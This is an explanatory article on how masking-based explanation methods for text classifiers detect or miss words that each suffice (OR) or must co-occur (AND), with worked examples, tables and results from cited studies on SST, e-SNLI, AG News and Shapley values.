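# How explanations of text classifiers handle words that each suffice and words that must occur together

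## What it means for words to suffice singly or only together

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, file news stories by topic, or separate hateful comments from harmless ones. Sebastiani, in *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, describes the task as giving a value of true or false to every pair of a document and a category. Until the late 1980s, most working systems used rules that experts wrote by hand. Since the 1990s, researchers have mostly used machine learning, in which an algorithm builds the classifier from documents that people have labelled. Unlike the earlier systems, a trained neural network has no written rules to read, so researchers often explain its decisions by hiding some of the words and seeing how the output changes.

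The results are easy to interpret when each word contributes separately, but words often depend on one another. In some texts any one of several words would be enough for the label, and in others the label appears only because several words occur together. The same procedure for hiding words can show one of these patterns clearly and miss the other entirely.

### Scores, masks and v(S)

Sebastiani distinguishes "hard" classification, where the system commits to true or false, from ranking, where it only orders documents or categories by how well they fit. A typical modern classifier combines the two by computing a score and then applying a threshold to get a label. The score may be a probability p, between 0 and 1, or a logit (log-odds), log(p/(1−p)), which can take any real value. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Usually the model computes the logit z first and then converts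 it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

Masking a word means hiding it from the classifier, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a neutral token or other text. The choice between these can affect the result. Much of the literature on explanations relies on masking. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that work by removing parts of the input. They showed that three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which output to observe, and how to summarize the results.

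Write N for the set of all words in a text and S for any subset of them. The score function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are visible. v(N) is the output on the full text, and v(∅) is the output with every word masked. A text of n words has 2^n subsets, so there are 4 values of v to compute for two words, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Computing them all is infeasible for a text of ordinary length. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which studies word combinations in large language models, varies only ten words from each prompt in its experiments and leaves the others in place.

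### Any one word, or all of them

In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (deep neural networks), Li and Zhang (2023) give an example sentence for each pattern, then express both patterns as formal terms in a decomposition of v. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective makes the review negative, and the effect goes away only when a mask covers both. This is a disjunctive (OR) interaction, in which the presence of any one of several words is enough for the output.

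The other sentence is "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only as a phrase, and hiding any of the three removes that meaning. This is a conjunctive, or AND, interaction, in which the output appears only if several words are all present.

In the simplest case, only two words in a text, A and B, matter. The output is 1 when the classifier gives the label and 0 when it does not. For comparison, the table's third column shows a case in which each word adds one half regardless of the other.

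| Words left visible | v(S) under OR | v(S) under AND | v(S) if additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B only | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three columns agree in the top and bottom rows, so comparing the full text with a blank one doesn't show how the words combine. The columns differ only in the two middle rows. Whether an explanation method can distinguish the columns depends on how it uses those two rows.

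### Removing one word and keeping one word

The leave-one-out test masks a single word and records the drop in the output. For word A, the drop is v(N) − v(N∖{A}), where N∖{A} means all the words except A. Under OR this is 1 − 1 = 0, because B still suffices, and B gets 0 for the same reason. Under AND it is 1 − 0 = 1 for each word.

The keep-only test goes the other way. It masks everything except the chosen word and records the output, which one then compares with the output on a blank text: v({A}) − v(∅). Under OR both words now get 1. Under AND both get 0, since neither does anything without the other. (In the additive column both tests give ½ for each word, so it makes no difference which one we run.)

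So someone who runs only the leave-one-out test on the film review will conclude that neither "boring" nor "disappointing" matters, although the two words account for the whole verdict. Someone who runs only the keep-only test on "take it easy" will wrongly conclude that none of the three words matters.

Covert and colleagues point out that both tests need only one masked input per feature, whereas many other summaries in principle need all 2^n. Their inventory lists six methods that score a feature by removing it alone and only one that scores it by including it alone, so the more common test is the one that misses OR.

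*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry for the internal parts of a neural network. Activation patching means running a network on one input while overwriting some of its internal values with values saved from a run on another input. If a researcher breaks one part at a time in an otherwise normal run, two parts joined by AND both show up, but two parts joined by OR do not, because the intact one still produces the output. Restoring one part at a time in an otherwise broken run reveals the parts joined by OR but not those joined by AND.

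Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, state the general version for networks of AND, OR and additive gates. Breaking parts of the network finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, restoring parts does the reverse, and either method finds additive gates. They add that current methods for finding such circuits mostly break parts, and so cannot fully recover the OR gates.

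### Necessary and sufficient words

Removing a word tests whether it is, in logical terms, necessary for the output, and keeping only that word tests whether it is sufficient. Each word is necessary but not sufficient when the output requires both words (AND), and sufficient but not necessary when either word is enough (OR).

A single "importance" score blurs this distinction. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, note that calling a word important can suggest either that the label will change if the word changes or that the label will stay as long as the word stays. In their example, "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should treat the word "women" as fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should not treat the word as sufficient, because just mentioning women is not hateful. A classifier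 that does so has a serious fault, which a single score could easily hide.

The same ideas extend from words to sets of words. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives definitions with a tolerance ε, which in the notation above come to this:

- S is sufficient if keeping only S leaves the output within ε of its original value, |v(S) − v(N)| ≤ ε.
- S is necessary if removing S brings the output within ε of its baseline value, |v(N∖S) − v(∅)| ≤ ε.

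The set {boring, disappointing} is necessary here in the sense that removing both words removes the negative verdict, even though removing either one alone does not. The set {boring} is sufficient but not necessary. This is an example of a general problem that *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* raises: a small set can preserve the output while leaving out other important features.

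Real classifiers rarely produce exact zeros and ones, so researchers also use graded versions of necessity and sufficiency. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity of a feature by changing that feature alone and counting how often the output flips. For sufficiency, it fixes the feature, lets all the others vary, and counts how often the output can still flip.

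Keeping only some of a text's words can also produce a stronger output than the full text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) shows a review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone get a higher probability of positive sentiment than the whole review, presumably because the other words lower it. A keep-only result may therefore partly reflect the removal of words that had the opposite effect.

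### The output one chooses to explain

So far v has been a yes or a no. When v is a graded score, whether two words look like an OR or an AND depends on which output we examine, even in a model where the words do not interact.

Suppose a classifier computes its logit by adding contributions. Two words contribute 4 each, and a constant, the bias, stands for everything else in the sum. Here is the same pair of words with two different biases.

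| Words left visible | Logit, bias −2 | Probability, bias −2 | Logit, bias −6 | Probability, bias −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 | −6 | 0.002 |
| one | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.88 |

With a bias of −2, one word raises the probability most of the way to its maximum and a second adds little, which looks like OR. The leave-one-out test gives each word 0.12 and the keep-only test gives it 0.76. With a bias of −6, one word hardly changes the probability and the second causes most of the increase, which looks like AND. The test results are then swapped, with 0.76 for leave-one-out and 0.12 for keep-only. In logits, all of these differences are 4.

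This happens because the logistic curve is steep around a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat at both ends, so the effect of a fixed step in the logit depends on where it starts. The output is in saturation when it is already near its ceiling and one more supporting word barely changes it. With a bias of −4, the interaction vanishes from the probabilities too. They are 0.018 with neither word, 0.5 with one and 0.982 with both, so both tests give each word 0.48.

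When an analyst studies two words in a real text and leaves the rest of the sentence in place, those other words become part of the bias, from which the score starts. The same two words of praise could then look like an OR in a mildly critical review and like an AND in a scathing one, even though the model treats each word the same way in both.

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. Where metrics disagree, they trust differences between logits most, because the network builds its output largely by addition. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) also recommends explaining logits where possible, because probabilities are generally not additive.

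A good argument against this advice is that people act on probabilities and labels. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes two hypothetical people, Alice and Bob, who get the same explanation from a risk model, that one more unit of some feature multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises from 0.10 to about 0.36 and she stays in the low-risk group, while Bob's risk changes by a different amount and his outcome is different. The log-odds explanation was correct for both, but neither could tell from it whether the decision would change.

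A threshold has the same effect as the logistic curve, but the change is more abrupt. If the classifier gives its label at a probability of 0.5 or more, the outputs for neither word, one word and both words are 0, 1, 1 with a bias of −2, which is exactly OR. With a bias of −6 they are 0, 0, 1, which is exactly AND. A website could also turn OR into AND by tightening its filter, without retraining the model. If the bias stays at −2 and the threshold rises to 0.95, one word (0.88) no longer passes, but two words (0.998) still do.

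Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out the consequences for the Shapley value, a popular score that averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features. Their model has two independent features and an additive logit. Each feature's score depends only on that feature when computed for the log-odds, but also on the other feature when computed for the probability or the accept-or-reject decision. The three sets of scores can disagree about which feature matters most, and even about whether a feature counts for or against the outcome.

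Still, the yes-or-no question is sometimes the right one. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) convert continuous scores into binary outcomes. They argue that a loan applicant probably cares less about why a credit score has its precise value than about why it falls below some cut-off, say 700. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an all-or-nothing measure may make a real contributor look irrelevant because it does not reach the threshold by itself, or make one contributor among many look like the only one because it happened to push the result past the threshold.

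Statisticians deal with this by stating the scale on which a claim holds. For example, *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, for log-probabilities and for log-odds. Similarly, the claim that two words form an OR is incomplete unless we specify which classifier output it describes.

### Rules that mix the two

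Few real categories are pure ORs or pure ANDs. Sebastiani reproduces a rule for recognising news stories about wheat, of the type used in Construe, a system that the Carnegie Group built for the Reuters news agency. A story counts as a wheat story if it contains "wheat" and "farm", or "wheat" and "commodity", or "bushels" and "export", or "wheat" and "tonnes", or "wheat" and "winter" without "soft". The rule is an OR of several ANDs. It needs the ANDs because a single word is often ambiguous ("bushels" could be of anything), and the OR because there are many ways to write about the same topic.

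Judgements about harmful text have a similar structure. According to *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), a text is toxic if even one contributing factor is present, so toxicity is an OR over factors. A single factor may itself be an AND. For example, the factor in "I hate women" requires both the hatred and the target.

Trained classifiers also pick up patterns that overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched for superficial patterns that two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, exploit when they judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They wrote each pattern as a Boolean expression, a condition that is either true or false of a text. To check that a model used a pattern, they edited the pattern out of the text and measured the change in the model's probability. Where several patterns held for the same text, they edited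 them out together by default, because if any one of the patterns is enough for the model, removing one at a time would show no effect. Joint editing makes it harder to say which pattern caused the change. For comments labelled as toxic, they also ran a stricter version that removed one pattern and preserved the others.

When a classifier's rule combines "and" with "or", both simple tests can give 0 to words that matter. For example, a classifier might call a review negative if it contains both "not" and "good", or if it contains "terrible", which has the form (A and B) or C. For the review "This film is not good, it is terrible", the leave-one-out test gives all three words 0, because masking any one of them leaves either "terrible" or "not good" in place. The keep-only test gives "terrible" 1 and the other two 0. So "not" and "good" get 0 from both tests, although together they are enough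 for the negative label. A and B also get 0 from both tests under the rule (A or B) and C when all three words are present, because removing one leaves the other, and neither can produce the label without C.

The missing words appear if we mask more than one word at a time. Once "terrible" is masked, also masking either "not" or "good" removes the negative label, so the leave-one-out score of each rises from 0 to 1.

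## Deleting words from a film review

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, contains the line "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT-based classifier to sort such sentences into positive and negative, then deleted each of the seven words in turn. The classifier still labelled all seven shortened sentences positive, with a confidence of 1.0. The leave-one-out test therefore gives every word a score of 0, including "entertaining".

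The likely reason is redundancy. Without "entertaining" the sentence still reads like praise with a word missing, and without "enormously" it still has "entertaining". The classifier may have learned an OR, in which either word is enough for a positive label. But seven zeros could also come from a classifier that labels every short text positive unless it contains a negative word. In that case no word in the sentence matters, alone or jointly. To tell the two apart, we need the classifier's output on a blank text, v(∅), or on a text with several words missing, and the leave-one-out test uses neither.

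In a negated phrase, by contrast, both words get a high score. If a classifier labels "The jokes are not funny" negative, deleting either "not" or "funny" should remove that label, because the first deletion reverses the meaning and the second leaves no judgement. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with "not" lowered the probability to 0.457.

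The confidence of 1.0 is also rounded, so a fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 would not show. In base-2 log-odds, the scale that Pham and colleagues use in their main experiments, that fall is 3.3. Log-odds might therefore still distinguish the seven words.

Deleting a single word usually has little effect in other texts too. On average, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on SST and by 4.9 on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On MultiRC, a reading test with texts of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the drop was 1.1 points. Deleting about half the words lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. These results are consistent with redundancy, but the average for single deletions also includes many words like "of" and "the", which nobody expects to matter.

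In a more informative example from e-SNLI, the sentence "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar" implies "Two women are at a bar". Of the 18 words and full stops in the two sentences, only "women" in the first changed the label when deleted alone. Deleting "bar" from the first sentence left the confidence at 0.97, perhaps because the drinks already suggest a bar. Deleting it from the second lowered the confidence to 0.54.

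### What to put in the word's place

Deleting a word is the simplest way to mask it, but this shifts the later words and can break the grammar. Many researchers instead replace the word with a neutral token, such as the one a model uses for unknown words or the one used to pad short texts to a standard length. This keeps the length the same, but the token itself may affect the model's output. When Kim and colleagues replaced the comma in their example with the padding token, the probability fell from 0.979 to 0.890, so the comma got a score of 0.089. In a text where either of two words suffices, this effect can make a redundant word look slightly necessary.

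The choice also matters for words that carry meaning. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) removed "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" from the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words". The probability of a positive label was 72% when unknown-word tokens filled the gaps and 88% when the words were deleted.

BERT also has a mask token, which marks the hidden words that the model learns to predict during its initial training. Kim and colleagues decided against using it because it never appears in the texts used to train the classifier on its task.

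Their own method, input marginalization, fills the gap with real words. BERT assigns a probability to every word that could stand there. The method then runs the classifier with each candidate inserted and takes a weighted average of the outputs:

average output = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × v(rest of the text with w inserted)

The sum runs over all candidates w. The word's score is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues save time by skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001.

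Under OR, the other sufficient word is still there, so the output is normally 1 whichever candidate fills the gap, and the masked word's drop stays at 0. Under AND, the output is 1 only if the candidate can replace the missing word. If BERT restores the original word with probability p and no other candidate works, the average output is p, and the drop is 1 − p instead of 1. A necessary word that is easy to guess therefore has a drop near 0, just as a redundant word does.

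Pham and colleagues show this with a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", which contradicts another about people preparing cars for racing. BERT restores "hot" with probability 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963. All three words get scores near zero, and stay there even after the researchers randomize the classifier's final layer. Each word is easy to guess from the other two, but the classifier may still need it.

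Such words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of the words in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, with an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86 in those cases. Pham and colleagues infer that the score of such a word cannot exceed about 0.19. But that limit applies to a drop in probability. Input marginalization uses log-odds, in which a fall from 0.999 to 0.82 is a drop of nearly 8. The problem should therefore be worst for words that BERT restores with near certainty, such as "hot".

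### Does filling the gap give better scores?

Kim and colleagues tested their method by replacing the highest-scoring words one after another, up to a fifth of the text, and tracking the classifier's confidence. If the scores are good, the confidence falls quickly, so the area under its curve is small. Input marginalization had an area of 0.497, compared with 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token.

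However, this test also used BERT to choose the replacements. Pham and colleagues repeated it, added plain deletion as a fourth way of scoring words, and ran a second version of the test that deletes the top words. Lower numbers are better.

| How the method masks a word to score it | SST, test deletes words | SST, test uses BERT's words | e-SNLI, test deletes words | e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words |
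|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Plain deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization ranks first when the test replaces words with ones from BERT. When the test deletes words instead, plain deletion ranks first and input marginalization ranks last. Each method ranks first when the test masks words the way it does, so neither version of the test can show which method's scores are better.

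Pham and colleagues therefore tried other comparisons. In one, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every SST text and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when the words were scored by plain deletion and to 76.2% when they were scored by input marginalization, a small but statistically significant advantage for deletion. At 20% and 30% there was no significant difference. Plain deletion also agreed somewhat better with the words that people had marked as important. On MultiRC its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.23, against 0.09 for input marginalization. They found no evidence that input marginalization was better than plain deletion.

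BERT's replacements did help a little with LIME, a method that scores words using many copies of a text, each missing about half its words. After the top 10% of words were removed and the classifier was retrained, accuracy was 74.0% with the replacements and 75.5% without them.

The argument for realistic replacements over masking is that a classifier learns from complete sentences, so its output on a text with many masked words may reveal little about how it treats normal text. The small losses of accuracy from single deletions suggest that this problem is minor for one word, but it grows with the number of masked words. Crothers and colleagues compared the internal representations of masked and unmasked texts and found that masking just two words put short SST sentences far outside the range of the training data.

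The objection matters more for OR than for AND. Deleting one word at a time does not reveal words that each suffice, and deleting several together takes the text further from what the classifier has learned.

### Grading an explanation by deleting the words it names

Researchers also use masking to grade explanations. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, propose two such metrics. If R is the set of words that an explanation names, then:

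- Comprehensiveness is v(N) − v(N∖R), the drop after removing the named words. High values are good.
- Sufficiency is v(N) − v(R), the drop after removing everything else. Low values are good, because they mean that the named words are nearly enough by themselves.

Suppose again that only A and B matter and that the output is 0 or 1.

| The explanation names | Comprehensiveness under OR | Sufficiency under OR | Comprehensiveness under AND | Sufficiency under AND |
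|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| only A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only an irrelevant word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When either A or B alone produces the label (OR), an explanation that names only A gets a perfect sufficiency score but scores poorly on comprehensiveness, because B still produces the label after A is deleted. When the label requires both words (AND), the same explanation gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, because deleting A removes the label, but scores poorly on sufficiency, because A alone does not produce it.

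The metrics can also penalize a partly correct explanation too heavily. Under OR, comprehensiveness gives 0 to an explanation that names only one of the two words, the same score it gives to one that names an irrelevant word. Sufficiency has the same problem under AND. A researcher who uses only one metric may therefore reject a half-right explanation as completely wrong.

For the many methods that rank all the words instead of naming a few, DeYoung and colleagues apply each metric to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, then average the results with those from a sixth step that selects no words. Even when the ranking is perfect, this average depends on the type of interaction. In a 20-word review with A and B at the top, the six steps select 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words (1% of 20 rounds to none). Average comprehensiveness is then 0.50 under OR and 0.67 under AND. Average sufficiency,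 where a lower score is better, is 0.33 under OR and 0.50 under AND. A perfect ranking therefore gets a better comprehensiveness score under AND but a better sufficiency score under OR.

On the benchmark's full-length film reviews, which average 774 tokens, LIME's rankings got a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09. Both values are low, as in the "only A" row under OR, which means that the top words almost suffice and so does the rest of the review. On e-SNLI, where texts average 16 tokens, the values were 0.44 and 0.39, so removing the top words did more damage and keeping only those words preserved less. Length explains part of the difference, because 10% of a review is 77 tokens and 10% of an e-SNLI text is one or two. e-SNLI might also rely more on combinations of words.

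The original human annotators of the film reviews had also marked enough evidence to justify each label, but not necessarily all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive annotations for part of the data. Without these, an explanation that includes evidence the original annotators left out would count as wrong.

A high score on these metrics doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on that detects when words are missing and changes the model's output only then. On a data set about the results of clinical trials, the add-on raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score on normal texts stayed at 58.2. This works because masked texts are easy to recognize.

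Chat models need a different version of the test, since many give no probabilities and tend not to answer when information is missing. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to list the words whose removal would make a film review's sentiment impossible to determine. They replaced those words with "REDACTED" and asked for the sentiment again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The explanation passed only if the model could no longer classify the review. This is a yes-or-no test of comprehensiveness, so a list with only one of two sufficient words fails. Mistral 7B did far better on film reviews than the much larger Llama 2 70B, which did poorly. Reviews often contain several words of praise or blame, so incomplete lists may account for some of the failures.

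### Masking until the label changes

Another approach masks words one at a time, most important first, until the label changes. Crothers and colleagues ranked words with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from a blank input to the real text, and masked each word by replacing it with the unknown-word token. Earlier words stay masked, so in principle this procedure can reveal an OR, where the label changes only once every sufficient word is masked.

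"The beautiful images and solemn words" kept its positive label throughout. The probability of that label fell from 99% to 72% as the three most important words were deleted, then rose to 95% when only "words" was left. Redundancy is a poor explanation for this, because "words" is not praise. The classifier seems to favour "positive" when there is little evidence either way. Pham and colleagues used a different classifier, but a similar default could have contributed to the seven zeros for "Enormously entertaining".

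About 35% of the SST texts kept their label throughout, for both BERT and RoBERTa. On Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity, the figure was 9% for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa, although their F1 scores were almost equal, at 90.3 and 90.7. Redundant words alone cannot explain the gap between 9% and 86%, because both models classified comments from the same data set.

A better explanation is that the models classify heavily masked text differently. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not make it toxic. Yet BERT's label changed for all but 9%, so most of the changes were probably from harmless to toxic, as unknown words replaced the text. Crothers and colleagues conclude that iterative masking can compare explanations of the same model but should not be used to rank different models by how interpretable they are.

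### Retraining after each deletion

Retraining is one way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), the type of test that Pham and colleagues used. ROAR removes the highest-scoring inputs from all training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If accuracy holds up, the scores may be poor, or several inputs may carry the same information, in which case accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

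*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the ranking puts "great" first and "movie" second, masking both still leaves "I really liked it", which reveals the sentiment. The paper's version of ROAR, Recursive ROAR, computes new scores from the retrained model after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on other words, so "liked" should move up the ranking and be masked in the next round.

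They checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same signal. Recursive ROAR matched the result of removing the inputs in the ideal order, but the original test did not. The two tests also differed on real data for diabetes diagnoses in health records of about 2,200 tokens, where scores based on gradients (how steeply the output responds to each word) passed only the recursive test.

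Removing every redundancy would require masking one token per round, and retraining that often takes too much compute. Madsen and colleagues mostly masked 10% of the tokens at a time, but they also tried masking the first ten tokens one by one. In one question-answering task, RoBERTa's accuracy was 30% after ten single steps and 65% after one batch of about 30 tokens. The single steps lowered accuracy more, despite masking fewer tokens, because the ranking was updated after each one. In a batch, all the tokens come from one ranking, where a redundant word can rank near the bottom.

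Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the test no longer examines the original model. That model may have used only "great" and ignored "liked", whereas a model retrained without "great" has to use other words. The result then shows that the data are redundant, but not that the original model had learned an OR. Backward selection avoids this problem because it keeps the model fixed while retesting the remaining words after each removal.

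Masking can also reveal a review's label. If it removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any remaining "bad" indicates a positive one. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make scores look worse than they are, but not better.

### Removing the telling words from news stories

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) tested whether such deletions matter to a large language model, DeepSeek-R1. The model was given 7,458 short items from AG News, which has four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Patil chose the words to delete using a separate linear classifier, in which each word adds to or subtracts from a label's score. These contributions show which words support the linear classifier's prediction and which contradict it.

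| Words removed | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.8475 |
| Random | 0.8537 |
| Contradicting | 0.8768 |

Accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points lower after removing the supporting words than after removing random words. Accuracy on the unaltered items was 84.7%, so removing the supporting words made almost no difference overall.

About 7.3% of individual predictions, however, differed depending on whether supporting or random words were missing. Only the version without random words was classified correctly in 276 cases, and only the version without supporting words in 230. If both kinds of removal were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence that removing the supporting words does more harm. Some predictions would presumably also differ between two random removals, so not all of the 7.3% reflects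 the importance of the supporting words.

The effect may be small because a news story usually contains many words that point to its topic. But single words can matter in AG News. In an example from Crothers and colleagues, a story about a recall vote in Venezuela also mentioned the oil market. Masking "vote" changed BERT's label from world news to business. Replacing "vote" with "election" did the same, which suggests that the story was close to the boundary between the two categories rather than that world news requires the word "vote".

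Several other causes fit Patil's result as well:

- DeepSeek-R1 may rely on different words from the linear classifier, or on their order and context, which the linear classifier largely ignores.
- It may infer the missing words from the rest of the story, as BERT does with "hot air balloons".
- Its confidence may have dropped without changing the label, which accuracy does not register.

Compared with random removal, deleting the contradicting words corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. This is evidence that the chosen words have some relevance to DeepSeek-R1. But deleting them also pushes each story towards the linear classifier's prediction, which helps whenever that prediction is right.

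A keep-only test, which gives DeepSeek-R1 only the supporting words, would help to separate these explanations. If those words produce the label, and the story without them does too, either part is sufficient, as in an OR. If those words don't produce the label, it also depends on something else in the story, and redundancy among the words that Patil removed cannot be the whole explanation.

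## Word scores for a classifier that looks for "nice" and "good"

The leave-one-out test misses words that each suffice, and the keep-only test misses words that must occur together. The Shapley value, a score from game theory, includes both tests because it averages a word's effect over every subset of the other words, from all of them to none. Lundberg and Lee (2017) made it the basis of SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

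To see what such a score can reveal, it helps to have a classifier whose rule we already know. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, invented several. The simplest reads a film review and returns a sentiment score:

- 0.9 if the text contains "very good";
- otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice";
- otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good";
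- otherwise 0.

The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 counts as a real difference in sentiment. Camburu and colleagues chose hand-written rules because nobody knows in advance how a trained network decides. They expect any problems to occur with networks too, since networks sometimes learn rules about as simple as this one.

### Two reviews worked out by hand

In game theory, the Shapley value divides what a group earns among its members. Here the words are the members, and v(S) is what the words in S earn. For a text of n words, the value of word i is

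φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other words. The second bracket is the change in output when word i joins S. The first is a weight. If we reveal the words of a blank text one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the words in S appear before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output at the moment the word appears.

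Take the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", which scores 0.7. Only "nice" and "good" ever change the output, so only their order matters. If "nice" appears first, it adds 0.7 and "good" then adds nothing. If "good" appears first, it adds 0.6 and "nice" adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", and every other word gets 0. (Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), here 0.7.)

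With two words, the Shapley value is the average of the keep-only and leave-one-out tests. For "nice" those tests give 0.7 and 0.1, and for "good" they give 0.6 and 0.

The minimal sufficient subset, the smallest set of words that preserves the output by itself, is {"nice"}, which returns 0.7 alone. "Good" alone returns only 0.6, so it is not in the subset, although its Shapley value is three-quarters of that of "nice".

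The disagreement is greater for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Three words now matter, and they can appear in six orders.

| Order of appearance | "nice" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice, very, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| nice, good, very | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good, nice, very | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
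| good, very, nice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.367 | 0.117 | 0.417 |

Camburu and colleagues print 0.116 for "very". The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. It leaves out "nice", which has the second-highest score, and includes "very", whose score is less than a third as large.

### Why OR and AND get the same scores

Suppose that k words matter and the output is 0 or 1. Under OR, the output rises to 1 when the first of the k words appears, and under AND, it rises when the last one does. In a random order, each word is equally likely to come first or last, so every word gets 1/k under both rules. Each word also gets 1/k if it adds 1/k to the output independently of the others. With two words, all three rules give ½ and ½, so you can't tell from the scores alone which rule the classifier follows.

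A more general reason is that the Shapley value stays the same when we exchange "kept" and "removed". Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, sets this out for committees that pass or reject a proposal. Each voting rule v has a dual,

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S)

which measures what is lost when S is removed. If v describes which groups can pass a proposal, v* describes which groups can block one. Suppose that any member of a group T can pass the proposal alone. To block it, one then needs every member of T, because a single member left outside could still pass it. The dual of "any one of T" is therefore "all of T", and the dual of OR is AND.

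If we remove words from the full text one at a time, each word's removal lowers the classifier's output by the same amount that adding it raises the output when we add the words in reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, including the reverse of each one, so each word gets the same score under v as under v*. The leave-one-out scores for v are instead the keep-only scores for v*, and vice versa, which is why each test detects only one of the two rules.

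Abe proves that the Shapley value is the only score for yes-or-no votes that satisfies this invariance and four other conditions. The score itself therefore fails to separate OR from AND, and computing it more precisely would not help. The properties that Lundberg and Lee use to justify SHAP don't separate the two rules either. They require that the scores add up to the output, that missing features get 0, and that a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution equal or larger in every context. Equal shares satisfy all three requirements under both rules.

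The argument also covers graded outputs. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) defines the dual for any score function and notes that the dual of a convex game is concave. A word adds more in a convex game when more of the other words are present, and less in a concave one, so taking the dual turns words that reinforce each other into words that overlap. For example, in the logistic classifier with two words of 4 logits each, the probabilities resemble an OR when the bias is −2 and an AND when it is −6, but each word's Shapley value is 0.44 in both cases.

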